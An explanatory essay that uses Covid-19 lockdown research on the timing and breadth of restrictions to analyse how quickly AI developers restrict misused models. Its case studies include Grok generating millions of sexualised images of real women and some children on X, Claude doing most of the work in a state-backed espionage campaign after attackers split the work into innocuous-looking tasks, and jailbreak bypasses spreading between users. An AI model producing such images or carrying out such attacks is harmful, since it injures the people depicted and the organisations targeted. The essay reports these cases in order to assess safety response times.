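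In *Comments on the nonpharmaceutical interventions in New York City and Chicago*, the historian Barry (2007) disputed the data on those two cities, the only ones he had checked. He questioned whether New York had ever isolated the sick and quarantined their contacts, although its health commissioner had told reporters that it would. Isolation and quarantine was the main measure that Markel and colleagues had credited to New York, the city that acted fastest in their study. In CDC's *A Commentary on the JAMA Study's Interpretation of the Influenza Experiences*, the team stood by its conclusion about early action. An error about New York alone would barely change a comparison of 43 cities, but similar errors in the other cities' records could change it substantially.

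### Modelling an earlier start in 2020

Modellers first estimate how fast the virus spread before and after the measures began. They then simulate the epidemic with the slowdown starting earlier, to see what an earlier start would have changed.

*Estimating the effects of lockdown timing on COVID-19 cases and deaths* (Arnold, Gilthorpe and colleagues, 2022) applied a simple version of this method to England. The government advised people to limit their contacts on 16 March 2020 and announced a lockdown on 23 March. Confirmed cases grew by about 21% a day before the advice took effect and about 6% a day afterwards, then shrank by about 4% a day after the lockdown. In the model, taking both steps a week earlier reduced total cases up to 1 June by 74%, or nearly fourfold, and prevented about 34,000 deaths. It also shortened the lockdown needed to reach the same low number of cases from 69 days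 to 35. These results don't independently support the formula, because the model consists of little else. Seven days of 21% growth multiply cases by 3.8, which is close to the fourfold reduction the model produced.

Sen Pei, Sasikiran Kandula and Jeffrey Shaman estimated that starting the measures a week earlier would have prevented 32,335 US deaths by 3 May 2020, or 49.4%, as quoted in Health Desk's *Data on the impact of COVID-19 vaccines on mortality in England*. A preliminary version, which Arnold and colleagues cite, gave 54% for one week and 89% for two. On those figures, starting one week earlier divides deaths by 2.2, and starting a second week earlier divides them by a further 4.2. If growth had been steady, the two factors would be equal. Americans may already have become more careful in the last week before the measures, so that starting one week earlier would have reduced deaths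 by a smaller factor.

*Key epidemiological drivers and impact of interventions in the 2020 SARS-CoV-2 epidemic* (Knock, Whittles and colleagues, 2021) describes a far more detailed model of England, with separate regions, age groups, hospitals and care homes, fitted to deaths, hospital admissions, test results and antibody surveys. In the model, locking down a week earlier reduced estimated deaths up to 1 July 2020 from 48,600 to 25,600 (range 15,900 to 38,400). Locking down a week later raised them to 132,800.

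The last column below gives the steady doubling time that would produce each result under the simple formula.

| Study | Change in start | Estimated effect | Factor | Implied doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arnold and colleagues, England | 7 days earlier | 74% fewer cases | 3.9 | 3.6 days |
| Pei, Kandula and Shaman, United States | 7 days earlier | 49% fewer deaths | 2.0 | 7.1 days |
| Knock and colleagues, England | 7 days earlier | 47% fewer deaths | 1.9 | 7.6 days |
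| Knock and colleagues, England | 7 days later | 173% more deaths | 2.7 | 4.8 days |

Comparisons of places that acted at different times tend to find a smaller effect of timing than the models do. *Evaluating the impact of stay-at-home orders* found that the timing of an order changed the time to the peak in cases and deaths by only about a day on average, although the effect was much stronger among regions that acted late. This is weak evidence against the models, because the date of a peak reveals little about its height and governments chose when to act partly in response to their outbreaks.

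### Why the English estimate is twofold

The virus's doubling time in England was much shorter than the 7.6 days in the table. Neil Ferguson, the Imperial College epidemiologist who worked on the model with Knock, put it at 3.7 to 4.2 days in mid-March (Ferguson (2023), in *Second Witness Statement of Professor Neil Ferguson*). At that speed, a week's delay should multiply deaths by a factor of 3.2 to 3.7.

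Ferguson offered one explanation in his first statement to the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2023), where he was describing deaths up to the end of November. If fewer people had caught the virus in spring, the autumn wave would have grown slightly faster and cancelled some of the gain. The published estimate stops at 1 July, before the autumn wave, so this explanation doesn't apply to it.

Another possibility is that the advice of 16 March had already slowed the epidemic. Replacing that week of advice with a week of lockdown would then prevent fewer infections than the formula predicts. If the growth rates found by Arnold and colleagues had changed on the same days as the policies, replacing a week of 6% growth with a week of 4% decline would have cut total infections by about 41%, compared with 74% for moving both the advice and the lockdown a week earlier.

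However, Knock and colleagues did not make that replacement in their model. Ferguson confirmed to Britain's Office for Statistics Regulation that the model had moved both the advice and the lockdown a week earlier, as the regulator reported in *Presentation of modelling in the Module 2 report*. The model therefore skipped a week of growth from before the advice, when the virus should have been spreading at close to full speed. Even earlier caution could still explain part of the gap, since some people were worried by early March, and on 12 March the government told anyone with a fever or persistent cough to isolate.

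Care homes may explain more of it. Knock and colleagues found that infections among care home residents kept rising after the lockdown began, and that residents accounted for 28% of Covid-19 deaths by 1 August. If an earlier lockdown had prevented none of those deaths but three quarters of all others, total deaths would have fallen by 54%. That assumption is extreme, because fewer infections outside would have meant fewer visitors and staff bringing the virus in. But the calculation shows how total deaths can fall by a smaller percentage when a lockdown protects one group poorly.

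The estimate is also very uncertain, with a range of 21% to 67% fewer deaths. An earlier version of the analysis, quoted by the Science Media Centre, gave 57%. It is unclear how much of the gap comes from early caution, care homes or other features of the model. The evidence for a large benefit from acting a week earlier is stronger than the evidence for any exact percentage.

### The UK inquiry and its critics

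The UK Covid-19 Inquiry, a public inquiry chaired by Baroness Hallett, adopted the estimate in November 2025. Its *Inquiry publishes second report and 19 recommendations* (2025) states that a mandatory lockdown on or immediately after 16 March would have meant about 23,000 fewer deaths in England by 1 July 2020, a reduction that the report's executive summary gives as 48%. The report makes no such claim about deaths over the whole pandemic, as the BBC's *UK did 'too little, too late', leading to thousands more Covid deaths* points out.

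The UK Covid-19 Inquiry also concluded that if the government had introduced restrictions before 16 March, the lockdown might have been shorter or unnecessary (*Module 2 Report 'In Brief' summary*). Ferguson had similarly argued to the inquiry that a government that acts sooner can use somewhat milder measures without more deaths, provided they bring R below 1. In the imaginary city, cutting R to 0.9 from day 10 leads to about 4,300 infections in total, slightly fewer than the 4,700 from cutting R to 0.8 from day 15, though the milder measures have to stay in place for longer.

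Advice alone would probably not have met that condition in England. Arnold and colleagues estimated that it lengthened the doubling time from under four days to about twelve, but cases were still growing. Sweden brought R below 1 with mostly voluntary measures, though Ferguson noted that it took longer than Britain or Denmark. He thought voluntary measures might have been enough in some parts of the UK but not in others. Earlier advice would still have left fewer infections to deal with and more time to decide whether a lockdown was needed.

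The statistician Simon Wood also worked backwards from daily deaths, as Flaxman and colleagues had, but he found that infections were probably falling before the lockdown started. With a colleague he then rebuilt Knock and colleagues' model, which had allowed the trend in transmission to change only on set dates, mostly when the government announced or introduced a policy. When Wood let transmission vary more freely, R dropped below 1 some days before the lockdown. He concluded that the lockdown probably did not bring R below 1 and that the milder measures may have done more than Knock and colleagues implied. He did not conclude that the lockdown had no effect.

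Hospital test data fit Wood's timing less well. Arnold and colleagues found that confirmed cases kept growing until between 3 and 7 April. Ferguson put the average time from infection to hospital admission at about nine days, which would place the peak in infections between 25 and 29 March, just after the lockdown began. This estimate is uncertain because delays vary and some patients caught the virus in hospital. Dating infections from deaths is no more exact. An error of a few days in the assumed delay moves the estimated peak by the same amount, and only a week separated the advice from the lockdown.

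If Wood is right, the delay still led to deaths, but mostly because the advice came late. Moving only the lockdown earlier would then have saved far fewer than 23,000 people. His result would also strengthen the inquiry's suggestion that earlier, milder steps could have been enough.

Johnston (2026) reports in *Covid inquiry under fire after claim 23,000 lives could have been saved* that two Oxford academics, Carl Heneghan and Tom Jefferson, criticised the 23,000 figure more broadly. They objected that it rests on untestable assumptions, such as how the public would have reacted to earlier restrictions. This is true of every counterfactual, including the claim that an earlier lockdown would have made little difference. They also said that the modelling had not appeared as a peer-reviewed study in a scientific journal, but Knock and colleagues had published it in *Science Translational Medicine*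 in 2021. Finally, they warned that scenarios are not predictions. That is a sound warning about projections made before an event, but it applies less to a model fitted afterwards to what happened, though such a model can still be wrong.

Their best objection is that the figure mixes the effect of earlier legal restrictions with that of earlier voluntary caution. The statistics regulator raised the same problem. The inquiry described a lockdown on 16 March, but the model assumed a lockdown on that date after a week of advice. Without that week of advice, a lockdown on 16 March would probably have prevented fewer deaths than the model implies.

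The regulator also objected to the executive summary's claim that modelling "has established" the reduction. *Ben Connah to Ed Humpherson* accepts on the inquiry's behalf that the word was too definitive, but maintains that the point about voluntary measures "does not change the position", because Hallett relied on all the evidence and not on one model. That is a fair defence of her conclusion that the lockdown came too late, but it doesn't make 23,000 the right figure for the choice ministers faced on 16 March.

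### When acting early can fail

The case for speed is weaker if a government can impose a measure only once and for a short time. If R starts at 2 and nobody intervenes, about 80% of an evenly mixing population eventually catches the virus. Suppose a government can stop almost all transmission for one month. If it acts near the beginning, nearly everyone is still susceptible when the month ends, a few remaining infections restart the epidemic, and about 80% still catch the virus. If it waits until half the population is immune, the epidemic cannot grow again afterward, and the total share infected stays close to 50%.

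Di Lauro, Kiss and Miller found in *Optimal timing of one-shot interventions for epidemic control* that the best date depends on the aim. A government should start its one intervention close to the peak to minimise the total number infected, somewhat earlier to keep the peak low and so protect hospitals, and early to postpone infections until better treatment arrives. In a country made up of loosely connected communities, it does better to time the measure separately for each one. London's epidemic, for instance, began about two weeks before most of England's.

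Similar reasoning influenced British policy. According to Hallett, government scientists at first advised against restrictions until the virus was nearer its peak, partly to build up immunity. On 13 March the government's scientific advisers agreed unanimously that completely suppressing the virus would cause a second peak. They were right that infections could return, but many people die while immunity builds. In a city of a million with a fatality rate of 1%, the perfectly timed single month of restrictions still leaves about 5,000 people dead. Measures that start on day 15 and stay in force limit deaths in that wave to 47. Di Lauro and colleagues themselves warn that a measure that looks unsustainable may prove tolerable if the disease is severe enough.

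A plan that depends on exact timing is also fragile. In 2021 Dylan Morris and colleagues calculated how best to use a time-limited measure to lower an epidemic's peak. Small timing errors made the peak much higher, both for the optimal plan and for simpler ones that performed nearly as well. They concluded that a dependable measure has to be strong, early and, if possible, sustained. British officials could not have timed a measure precisely in March 2020. Ferguson told the UK Covid-19 Inquiry that the data available on 11 March missed more than 90% of hospitalised cases, which put the real epidemic about two weeks ahead of the recorded one. If cases double every four days, a two-week lag understates them about elevenfold.

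The length of a measure can matter even when a government is free to repeat it. *Association of tiered restrictions and a second lockdown with COVID-19 deaths* modelled England's autumn wave and found that the actual start date of 5 November was roughly the best among the lockdown scenarios it compared. A four-week lockdown that starts earlier also ends earlier, with more of the winter to come. The inquiry nevertheless favoured a short lockdown in late September or early October.

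Acting early is therefore the better policy if growth is fast, the measure brings R below 1, and the government can maintain or repeat it until a vaccine or treatment is ready. The case for waiting is strongest if only one short intervention is possible and no better option is expected. A government that acts on the first signs will also sometimes shut down a country over an outbreak that would have faded by itself, and none of these models includes that harm. According to Ferguson, British officials in early 2020 never formally compared the harm from overreacting with the harm from doing too little.

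### Delay on a hosted model

The formula applies only where misuse spreads. Suppose a model produces 50 harmful outputs a day. If they come from a few fraudsters who keep their method secret, a week's delay allows 350 more. If a jailbreak is circulating and harmful outputs double every 3.5 days, the same delay allows about 760, and by the end of the week the model is producing 200 a day. A developer dealing with the fraudsters may reasonably spend a few days finding out whom to restrict.

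Withdrawing a hosted model also ends the misuse on that service much faster than a lockdown ends an epidemic. At Arnold and colleagues' growth rates, about 70% of the infections in England's first wave would have happened after the lockdown began. When a developer cuts off all access, misuse on its own service stops immediately, and the developer doesn't need to keep the model offline for longer just because it acted late. But the people who learned the jailbreak during the delay still know it, so a delay makes it more important that the repair works well.

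A developer doesn't usually have to save its one intervention for the right moment, since it can switch a safety classifier on again whenever it likes. But it does have a reason to delay a ban, because banning the first account it identifies may warn an organised group before the developer has found the group's other accounts. Whether it should investigate for a few more days first depends on how much harm the known account can do in the meantime.

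## How misuse of an AI model spreads and how fast developers have responded

Misuse of an AI model sometimes spreads like an epidemic and sometimes doesn't grow at all. The documented cases fall into three patterns. The first is imitation, where people see what others have made a model do and ask for the same thing. The second is the shared bypass, where one user discovers a way around a model's safeguards and then teaches, publishes or sells it. The third is the single capable actor, who can do grave harm even if nobody copies them. A case can combine these patterns, but the effect of a day's delay in responding is different for each.

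### Imitation: Grok on X

Elon Musk's company xAI makes the chatbot Grok and owns the social network X, where Grok has a public account. Users can reply to someone's photo and ask Grok to alter it, and Grok posts the result publicly. In late December 2025 a new button made it easy to edit existing images, according to the newsletter Deepfake Watch, and users began asking Grok to undress women in other people's photos. Among recent requests of this kind, the earliest that The Quint, an Indian news site, found Grok fulfilling was from 17 December. By 30 December there were hundreds.

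On 31 December Musk posted a Grok-generated picture of himself in a bikini. In the New York Times investigation *Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images*, Conger, Freedman and Thompson (2026) counted 311,762 images from Grok's account in the nine days before that post. In the next nine days, from 31 December to 8 January, they counted more than 4.4 million, about 14 times as many, with almost 600,000 on the busiest day.

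Many of these images were harmless, so two teams estimated how many were sexualised. The Times used one AI model to find pictures of women among 525,000 images from 1 to 7 January and another to judge whether a picture was sexual, then checked a selection by hand. It estimated that sexualised images of women made up at least 41% of the total, or 1.8 million images. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a non-profit that researches online abuse, used AI to help classify a random sample of 20,000 images from 29 December to 8 January. It judged 12,995 of them, or 65%, to be sexualised, according to The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images*. That share implies about three million sexualised images out of an estimated 4.6 million.

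The gap between 41% and 65% is far too large to be due to chance in samples of this size. The center counted men, women and children, including anyone in underwear or swimwear. It also found 101 sexualised images of children, which it scaled up to an estimate of more than 23,000. Because the sample contained so few of these images, chance alone makes that estimate uncertain by about a fifth in either direction. Neither team could tell how many of the adults had agreed to the picture.

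Other counts from the same days are harder to combine. Bloomberg Law's *Musk's Grok AI Generated Thousands of Undressed Images Per Hour* (2026) reports that the researcher Genevieve Oh found about 6,700 sexualised images an hour over a full day in early January. That is about 160,000 a day, not far from the average of 200,000 that the Times estimate implies. The detection company Copyleaks had estimated one a minute on 31 December, according to Indicator, a publication about online deception. Copyleaks called its figure conservative and counted only the images it had observed, so the roughly hundredfold gap between its figure and Oh's is not a reliable measure of growth over that week.

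There is good evidence that users copied one another. Grok's images were public and so could easily spread (Fortune, 2026). The Guardian's *Hundreds of nonconsensual AI images being created by Grok on X* describes about 500 posts, collected by a researcher at Trinity College Dublin, in which users coached one another on their prompts. The Centre for Information Resilience (CIR), a research group, gathered about 1,600 requests from a single hour on 7 January. More than half used similar or repeated wording, according to CIR's *Grok’d*. However, CIR searched by keyword, which makes requests look more uniform than they are.

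But the growth was unlike an epidemic's. If output had grown at a steady rate, fast enough to multiply the nine-day total by 14, it would have doubled every 2.4 days and reached about 1.2 million images a day by 8 January, but the actual peak was half that. Output seems to have jumped after 31 December and then levelled off, as it would if most users had started at once after seeing a few popular posts and news stories. Epidemiologists see a similar pattern when many people drink from one contaminated well, and closing the well then matters more than working out who infected whom.

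After misuse jumps like this, each day of delay allows about as much of it as the day before. For Grok, that was roughly 200,000 sexualised images of women a day, based on the Times's figures. If X had limited Grok on 4 January instead of 8 January, and the limit had stopped all such images, it would have prevented about 800,000 of the 1.8 million. Acting before 31 December could have prevented nearly all of them, but X would have had only a few hundred known requests to justify the limit at that point.

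### What X's restrictions achieved

xAI had been warned. The Midas Project, an AI oversight group, says it told the company in August 2025 that Grok was "essentially a nudification tool waiting to be exploited", as Deepfake Watch reported. On 2 January India's IT ministry gave X 72 hours to deal with the images, according to a Rest of World report quoted in Pixel Envy's *Grok Is Being Used to Depict Horrific Violence Against Real Women*. X publicly promised on 4 January to act against illegal content, yet Fortune found Grok still fulfilling such requests on 6 January.

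X's first restriction, on 8 January, limited Grok's image generation to paying users. Bloomberg Law's *XAI Limits Grok Images After Uproar Over Sexualized Content* (2026) reported that the limit was in force on 9 January but that the separate Grok app still made images for free. On 14 January X announced that Grok's account would no longer edit photos of real people to put them in revealing clothing, even for subscribers. Kapoor's *Musk's xAI curbs sexually explicit image generation in Grok* (2026) reported that X would also stop users from generating such images in countries where they are illegal.

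AI Forensics, a Paris non-profit, found that around half of 20,000 images on X from 25 December to 1 January showed people in minimal attire. On 13 and 14 January the share was below 10%, according to its *AI-Generated Image Abuse* (2026). Conger and colleagues found that the paywall had also significantly reduced the total number of images. If the share was still about half at the height of the surge, the number of images showing people in minimal attire must have fallen by more than four fifths.

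It is much harder to say which restriction caused the fall. AI Forensics took its second sample on the day X announced the wider block and the day before. Either xAI had switched on the new safeguards before the announcement, or the paywall and other changes had already caused most of the fall.

Publicity and legal pressure changed in the same week. Indonesia blocked Grok on 10 January and Malaysia did so a day later. Britain's media regulator announced an investigation on 12 January, and California's attorney general followed on 14 January. Some users may have stopped because they feared prosecution or because the fad was passing. Outsiders can only compare the images before and after, the same weak comparison that made individual NPIs hard to judge. xAI could learn more from its own logs by comparing countries where the legal block applied with countries where it did not, since users in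 both saw much of the same news.

The figures also cover only Grok's public posts on X. CIR found that Grok's website would still undress people in photos without a login. AI Forensics found far more explicit images there and on the app than on X, and was still finding images of apparent minors on 19 January. Nobody outside xAI can count the private images or tell how many users moved there from X. *Deepfake Pornography is Resilient to Regulatory and Platform Shocks* (2026) cites research on an earlier case of displacement, in which a dedicated site grew after Reddit removed its deepfakes forum. Still, private images don't lead other people to make their own unless someone posts them elsewhere. Restricting the public account can therefore stop a trend from spreading even if much of the abuse continues.

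### Shared ways around safeguards

A bypass can spread more like a virus, because everyone who learns it can teach it to others. The day after X introduced its paywall, CIR's analysts took 15 minutes to find two workarounds that Grok users had adopted.

The fullest evidence on frontier language models comes from Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026), which describes operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. In November 2025, Anthropic described how one suspected state-sponsored group organised a largely automated cyberattack. By September 2026, the company had seen the same way of working in every class of attacker it investigated, from state services to lone individuals. Several used attack software that anyone can download.

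This shows that the method spread, but not how it spread. Attackers may have learned it from each other, from public software or from Anthropic's account of it, or some may have worked it out themselves. In a few cases the teaching is explicit. One person running an influence operation was building a course on the workflow, and a Chinese state security bureau wrote a manual for its staff.

A bypass can also spread through trade and automation, which may be faster than word of mouth and can make misuse jump overnight instead of doubling gradually. Anthropic found one account that resold access to Claude to more than a dozen unrelated customers, who exchanged tens of thousands of messages with the model within days. Separately, an AI lab that wanted to copy Claude's abilities sent more than 12,000 test requests, each using a different technique to extract the model's hidden reasoning. Most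 failed, and the lab built a larger campaign on the ones that worked.

Anthropic gives no growth rate for any of these methods. In a separate analysis of 832 accounts it had banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026, Anthropic found that attackers were using AI in later and more complex stages of their operations. But it selected accounts with enough detail to study, so the number of accounts is weak evidence of how fast misuse was growing.

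Misuse that spreads through sharing should also stop growing sooner than an epidemic does, because few users want to break into a company or build a weapon, while nearly everyone could catch Covid-19 in 2020. In the earlier example of a service with 100 dangerous accounts among ten million, if one of them discovers a bypass and the number who know it doubles every 3.5 days, all 100 will know it in a little over three weeks. A developer that takes a month to respond would be too late to slow the spread. The number of dangerous accounts could grow beyond 100, however, if the bypass makes misuse easy enough to tempt people who would not otherwise have tried.

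### Single capable actors

In mid-September 2025 Anthropic detected a Chinese state-sponsored group using Claude to spy on about 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions and government agencies. According to Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), people chose the targets and approved the main steps, while Claude did 80% to 90% of the tactical work. A handful of the intrusions succeeded. Claude exaggerated or invented some findings, so the attackers had to check its results.

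The group misled Claude about the purpose of the work and divided it into tasks that each looked legitimate. Anthropic noticed only because the activity went on for so long. Anthropic does not state when the misuse began, so the time to detection is unknown. Over the ten days after detection, it mapped the operation and banned accounts as it identified them.

Ten days is a long time for attacks this fast. In Anthropic's examples, Claude needed one to four hours to find and exploit a weakness and two to six hours to extract and sort a database, with no more than twenty minutes of human review. Anthropic doesn't report how much the remaining accounts did during those ten days. The harm from the delay depends on what one group could finish before it lost access, so it matters little whether other groups were copying the method.

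In the cases Anthropic published in September 2026, attackers moved at similar speeds. A French-speaking hacktivist attacked European political parties, media and think tanks for a month, working entirely with stolen API keys, the secret codes that let a customer's software use the customer's account. The attacker got into at least 14 of 42 targets, or about one every two days. People linked to the extortion group ShinyHunters used one stolen key for roughly three weeks. In one of their attacks, they went from one stolen access token to full control of the victim's cloud systems in about three hours.

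A ban can come too late to prevent harm. A former editor-in-chief of Sputnik Moldova, a Russian state outlet, used Claude to produce articles and spread fabricated claims about Moldova's president before the parliamentary election of 28 September 2025. Anthropic's report covers only operations that the company disrupted from December onwards, so the ban came at least two months after the vote. In other cases, the user has already built something that keeps working after the ban. A consultant used Claude to design a mass surveillance platform for Mali's intelligence service. The platform runs on local computers with a different model, so the ban ended the design work but didn't shut down the platform.

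A long delay before a ban can also do little harm. A French advertising agency used Claude to fill about 70 fake news sites with at least 8,913 articles. The sites were publishing near-identical stories by 11 September 2025, almost three months before the earliest possible date of the ban. But Anthropic found little sign that real people had engaged with most of the articles.

In May 2026 one of Anthropic's safety classifiers immediately blocked requests for help with a grant application that proposed making the chikungunya virus more transmissible. The requests had come through a platform that served dozens of researchers and hid its location and content from Anthropic. The company banned the associated accounts that month, but the platform's operator returned within days.

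Also in May, Anthropic discovered a researcher who had spent several weeks planning experiments on adapting bird flu to mammals. Classifiers had limited the researcher to Anthropic's weakest models, which gave mainly clerical help, so the slow detection mattered less than it might have. Anthropic does not allege that the scientists in either case intended harm.

### Response times

The table gives the intervals stated in the sources or implied by their dates. For Grok, the table uses 4 January, when X promised to act, as the date of detection, although X may well have known about the misuse earlier.

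| Case | Pattern | First misuse to detection | Detection to restriction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok on X, 2025–26 | Imitation | 18 days from the earliest request found | 4 days to the paywall, 10 to the wider block |
| Espionage campaign, 2025 | Single actor | Not stated | Bans over the following ten days |
| Hacktivist, 2026 | Single actor | Not stated; the campaign lasted a month | Not stated |
| ShinyHunters affiliates, stolen key | Single actor | Not stated; about three weeks of use | Not stated |
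| Virus research platform, 2026 | Shared bypass | Immediate for the blocked requests; not stated for the platform | Within the same month |
| Bird flu research, 2026 | Single actor | Several weeks | Not stated |

The table covers only a few cases, and Anthropic selected its own cases for being the most notable rather than the most typical. The table also cannot include misuse that developers never detected, so the usual time to detection is probably longer than these examples suggest.

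Deciding to act was the slowest step in X's response to the misuse of Grok. The images were public, journalists and researchers were counting them, and governments had complained, so better monitoring would have sped up the response very little. If X knew about the problem before 4 January, it detected the misuse sooner than the table implies but then took even longer to act.

When a single actor misuses a model, the main delay is more often in detection. The hacktivist's traffic was mixed with that of the keys' legitimate owners, and the virus research platform used a service that kept no record of its content. Investigation also takes time. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence* lists its steps as detecting, investigating, attributing, disrupting and strengthening safeguards, so two stages of inquiry come before a ban.

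Anthropic also relied partly on outsiders. A tip from an investigative group led it to a Russian influence operation in the Central African Republic, and one from OpenAI led it to another operation in Kenya. But Anthropic can sometimes see an influence campaign earlier than social networks can, while the organisers are still writing the material.

The epidemic evidence on delay applies best to a bypass that is still spreading between users, where slow detection and slow repair both do a lot of harm. It applies to imitation only while a trend is starting to grow, and Grok's trend grew so suddenly that X had almost no time to act at that stage.

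With a lone attacker, the harm from each extra day of delay need not grow. If the hacktivist's successes were evenly spaced, catching the campaign a week sooner would have spared about three organisations, and a week's delay would have done no more harm at the start than at the end.

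## Breadth: restricting everything or only the dangerous part

A developer that decides to restrict a model must also decide how much of it to switch off. Governments made similar choices many times in 2020. They introduced Covid-19 restrictions in different orders and combinations, so researchers could try to estimate what each measure added to the others.

### What each measure added

Brauner, Mindermann and colleagues (2020), in *Inferring the effectiveness of government interventions against COVID-19*, studied 41 countries, 34 of them in Europe, from January to May 2020. They inferred R from cases and deaths, much as Flaxman and colleagues had done from deaths alone, and assumed that each measure cuts R by the same percentage whatever else is in force. Their larger data set contained more days when one measure applied without another. Summed across countries, there were on average 504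 such days for each pair of measures.

A ban on gatherings of more than ten people cut R by 42%, compared with 34% for a limit of 100 and 23% for a limit of 1,000. Closing schools and universities cut it by 38%. Closing bars, restaurants, gyms and other high-risk businesses cut it by 18%, and extending the closure to most non-essential businesses raised that to 27%. A stay-at-home order cut R by a further 13%. Countries that issued such an order nearly always had the other measures in force too, so the 13% is only the order's additional effect. Flaxman and colleagues' figure of 81% for lockdown includes much of the other measures' effect.

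The table applies these central estimates one after another, starting from the average R of 3.3. The last column assumes five days between rounds of infection.

| Measure added | Cut in R | R afterwards | Time for new infections to halve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gatherings limited to ten people | 42% | 1.9 | Still growing |
| Schools and universities closed | 38% | 1.2 | Still growing |
| High-risk businesses closed | 18% | 0.97 | About four months |
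| Most other non-essential businesses closed | 11% | 0.87 | 24 days |
| Stay-at-home order | 13% | 0.75 | 12 days |

The first measure lowers R by 1.4 and the last by only 0.1, a case of diminishing returns. This result partly follows from Brauner and colleagues' assumption that each measure cuts R by a fixed percentage, which lowers R by less when R is already small. The stay-at-home order's percentage, 13%, is also low because the order came last. If a country had ordered people to stay at home before closing anything, the order would also have emptied the schools and bars, and would probably have cut R by far more.

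A government might still want to close most other businesses and order people to stay at home, because infections would then fall about ten times as fast. With only high-risk businesses closed, R is just below 1, so the restrictions would have to last for many months. The narrower package also leaves little room for error. If the limit on gatherings cut R by 38% instead of 42%, R would be 1.04 and infections would keep growing. An error of that size is quite possible, since Brauner and colleagues' range for the limit is 17% to 60%. Their range for the stay-at-home order runs from a 31% cut in R to a 5% increase.

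The ranking is more certain than the percentages. Brauner and colleagues repeated the analysis under 206 sets of assumptions, and the stay-at-home order added less than 17.5% in 96% of them. *Estimating the effects of non-pharmaceutical interventions on the number of new infections* applied another model to the same data and found smaller effects, but their order was very similar. Neither check can fully separate the effects of the measures from those of the public's growing caution. School closures may have convinced many people that the virus was serious, in which case part of the 38% came from adults being more careful elsewhere.

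### How far other rankings agree

*Ranking the effectiveness of worldwide COVID-19 government interventions* (Haug, Geyrhofer and Londei, 2020) applied four statistical methods to a list of 6,068 measures compiled by the Complexity Science Hub, a research institute. According to the Novel Coronavirus Research Compendium, a Johns Hopkins project that reviewed Covid-19 research, cancelling small gatherings, closing schools and restricting travel were most effective, and measures such as disinfecting surfaces were least effective. The Hub reported that cheaper and less disruptive measures can be as effective as a national lockdown.

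Haug and colleagues also found that a measure's effect depends on when it starts and what is already in force, so no ranking holds everywhere. The study's four methods rest on similar assumptions, as the Johns Hopkins reviewers pointed out, so their agreement is less impressive. *COVID-19 non-pharmaceutical intervention portfolio effectiveness and risk communication predominance* used the same data and a similar model, but gave first place to informing the public about the risk.

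The results for deaths are similar to those for infections. Stokes, Turner and colleagues (2022) compared 130 countries in *The relative effects of non-pharmaceutical interventions on wave one Covid-19 mortality*. To limit reverse causation, they compared the measures each country had taken before its first Covid-19 death with deaths over the next 24 days. They then repeated this with measures taken up to two weeks after the first death. Earlier and stricter workplace closures were associated with fewer deaths in the first comparison, and school closures were in the second. Stay-at-home orders had no significant association with deaths in either.

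The size of the school effect is hard to believe for a typical country. One extra step on a three-step scale, maintained for the whole period, was associated with 1.23 fewer deaths per million people each day, or about 30 per million in total. The average country had recorded only 24 deaths per million by the end of the period. A few badly hit countries probably account for much of the estimate.

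Stokes and colleagues suggest that closures matter most where contact is compulsory. Pupils and employees have to turn up unless their school or workplace closes, whereas anyone can skip a party. They cite American research that found movement fell by 61% in counties with stay-at-home orders and 52% in counties without them. An order to stay at home can't add much if most people are already there.

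This explanation doesn't carry over to the misuse of AI. People avoided parties largely because they feared catching the virus, while a fraudster has no such reason to stop. A developer can't count on dangerous users to restrict themselves. It can still expect diminishing returns from further restrictions, because its earlier safeguards may already have stopped most of these users.

### When safety measures are already in place

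By the autumn of 2020, schools had smaller groups, better ventilation and regular testing, and many people were avoiding crowds. In *Understanding the effectiveness of government interventions against the resurgence of COVID-19*, Sharma, Mindermann and colleagues (2021) estimated what closures added to these precautions. They studied 114 regions of seven European countries between August 2020 and January 2021. Governments introduced measures further apart in time than in spring, so the study could estimate separate effects for 17 measures instead of seven.

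Closing all schools and universities now cut R by only 7%. Business closures still cut it by 35%, but the effect varied by type of business. Closing nightclubs contributed about 12%, as did closing restaurants and pubs, and closing shops and services such as hairdressers. Closing zoos, museums, theatres and similar venues contributed only 3%, so a government could have left them open with little effect on R.

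Limits on gatherings are an exception to diminishing returns. A limit of ten people or more had little effect in the second wave, while a ban on all gatherings, even between two people, cut R by 26%. Sharma and colleagues think people were already avoiding large groups and often ignored the rules on private visits. A restriction is too narrow to work if it forbids only what people have already stopped doing.

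They also tested both sets of estimates on the third wave, in early 2021. The first-wave estimates overpredicted changes in R by an average of 18 percentage points, compared with 2 points for the second-wave estimates. A developer could make the same mistake by judging a shutdown against the harm an unprotected model would do, rather than against the misuse that still gets past existing safeguards.

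### Targeting places and people

Governments could also restrict the same activity less severely. Serina Chang and colleagues modelled this in *Mobility network models of COVID-19 explain inequities and inform reopening* (2021). They used mobile phone data to simulate how people in ten large American metropolitan areas moved between their neighbourhoods and places such as restaurants, gyms and shops. In their model of Chicago, 10% of venues accounted for 85% of the infections at venues.

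In the Chicago model, capping each venue at 20% of its maximum occupancy prevented more than 80% of new infections but only 42% of visits. Doubling the number of people in a room raises infections about fourfold, because twice as many people could catch the virus and each shares the air with twice as many who might have it. A cap removes visits at the busiest hours, which are the most dangerous, and doesn't affect quiet hours. These figures are a model's predictions, not results from cities that tried the cap.

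*Essential Business Visits and Social Vulnerability* notes that the same simulation had higher infection rates in disadvantaged neighbourhoods, which the simulation's researchers attributed to differences in movement. Unlike a general appeal to stay in, a cap on crowding in shops protects people who can't work from home.

Economists asked instead which people to restrict. In *Optimal Targeted Lockdowns in a Multi-Group SIR Model* (2020), Daron Acemoglu and three colleagues divided American adults into young, middle-aged and old, because the old were much more likely to die if infected. In their model, a policy that treated the groups differently led to fewer deaths for the same economic loss than any uniform lockdown. Most of the gain came from a stricter and longer lockdown for the oldest group alone, so treating the young and middle-aged differently from each other added little. Reducing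 contact between the groups and isolating infected people improved the results further.

That condition is difficult to meet, because older people depend on carers and relatives. Suppose an epidemic with an R of 2 infects 80% of a city. If older residents cut their contacts by four fifths while everyone else carries on as usual, about 28% of them still catch the virus, because it is so common around them. Targeting prevents about two thirds of the infections that would otherwise have occurred in the group it protects.

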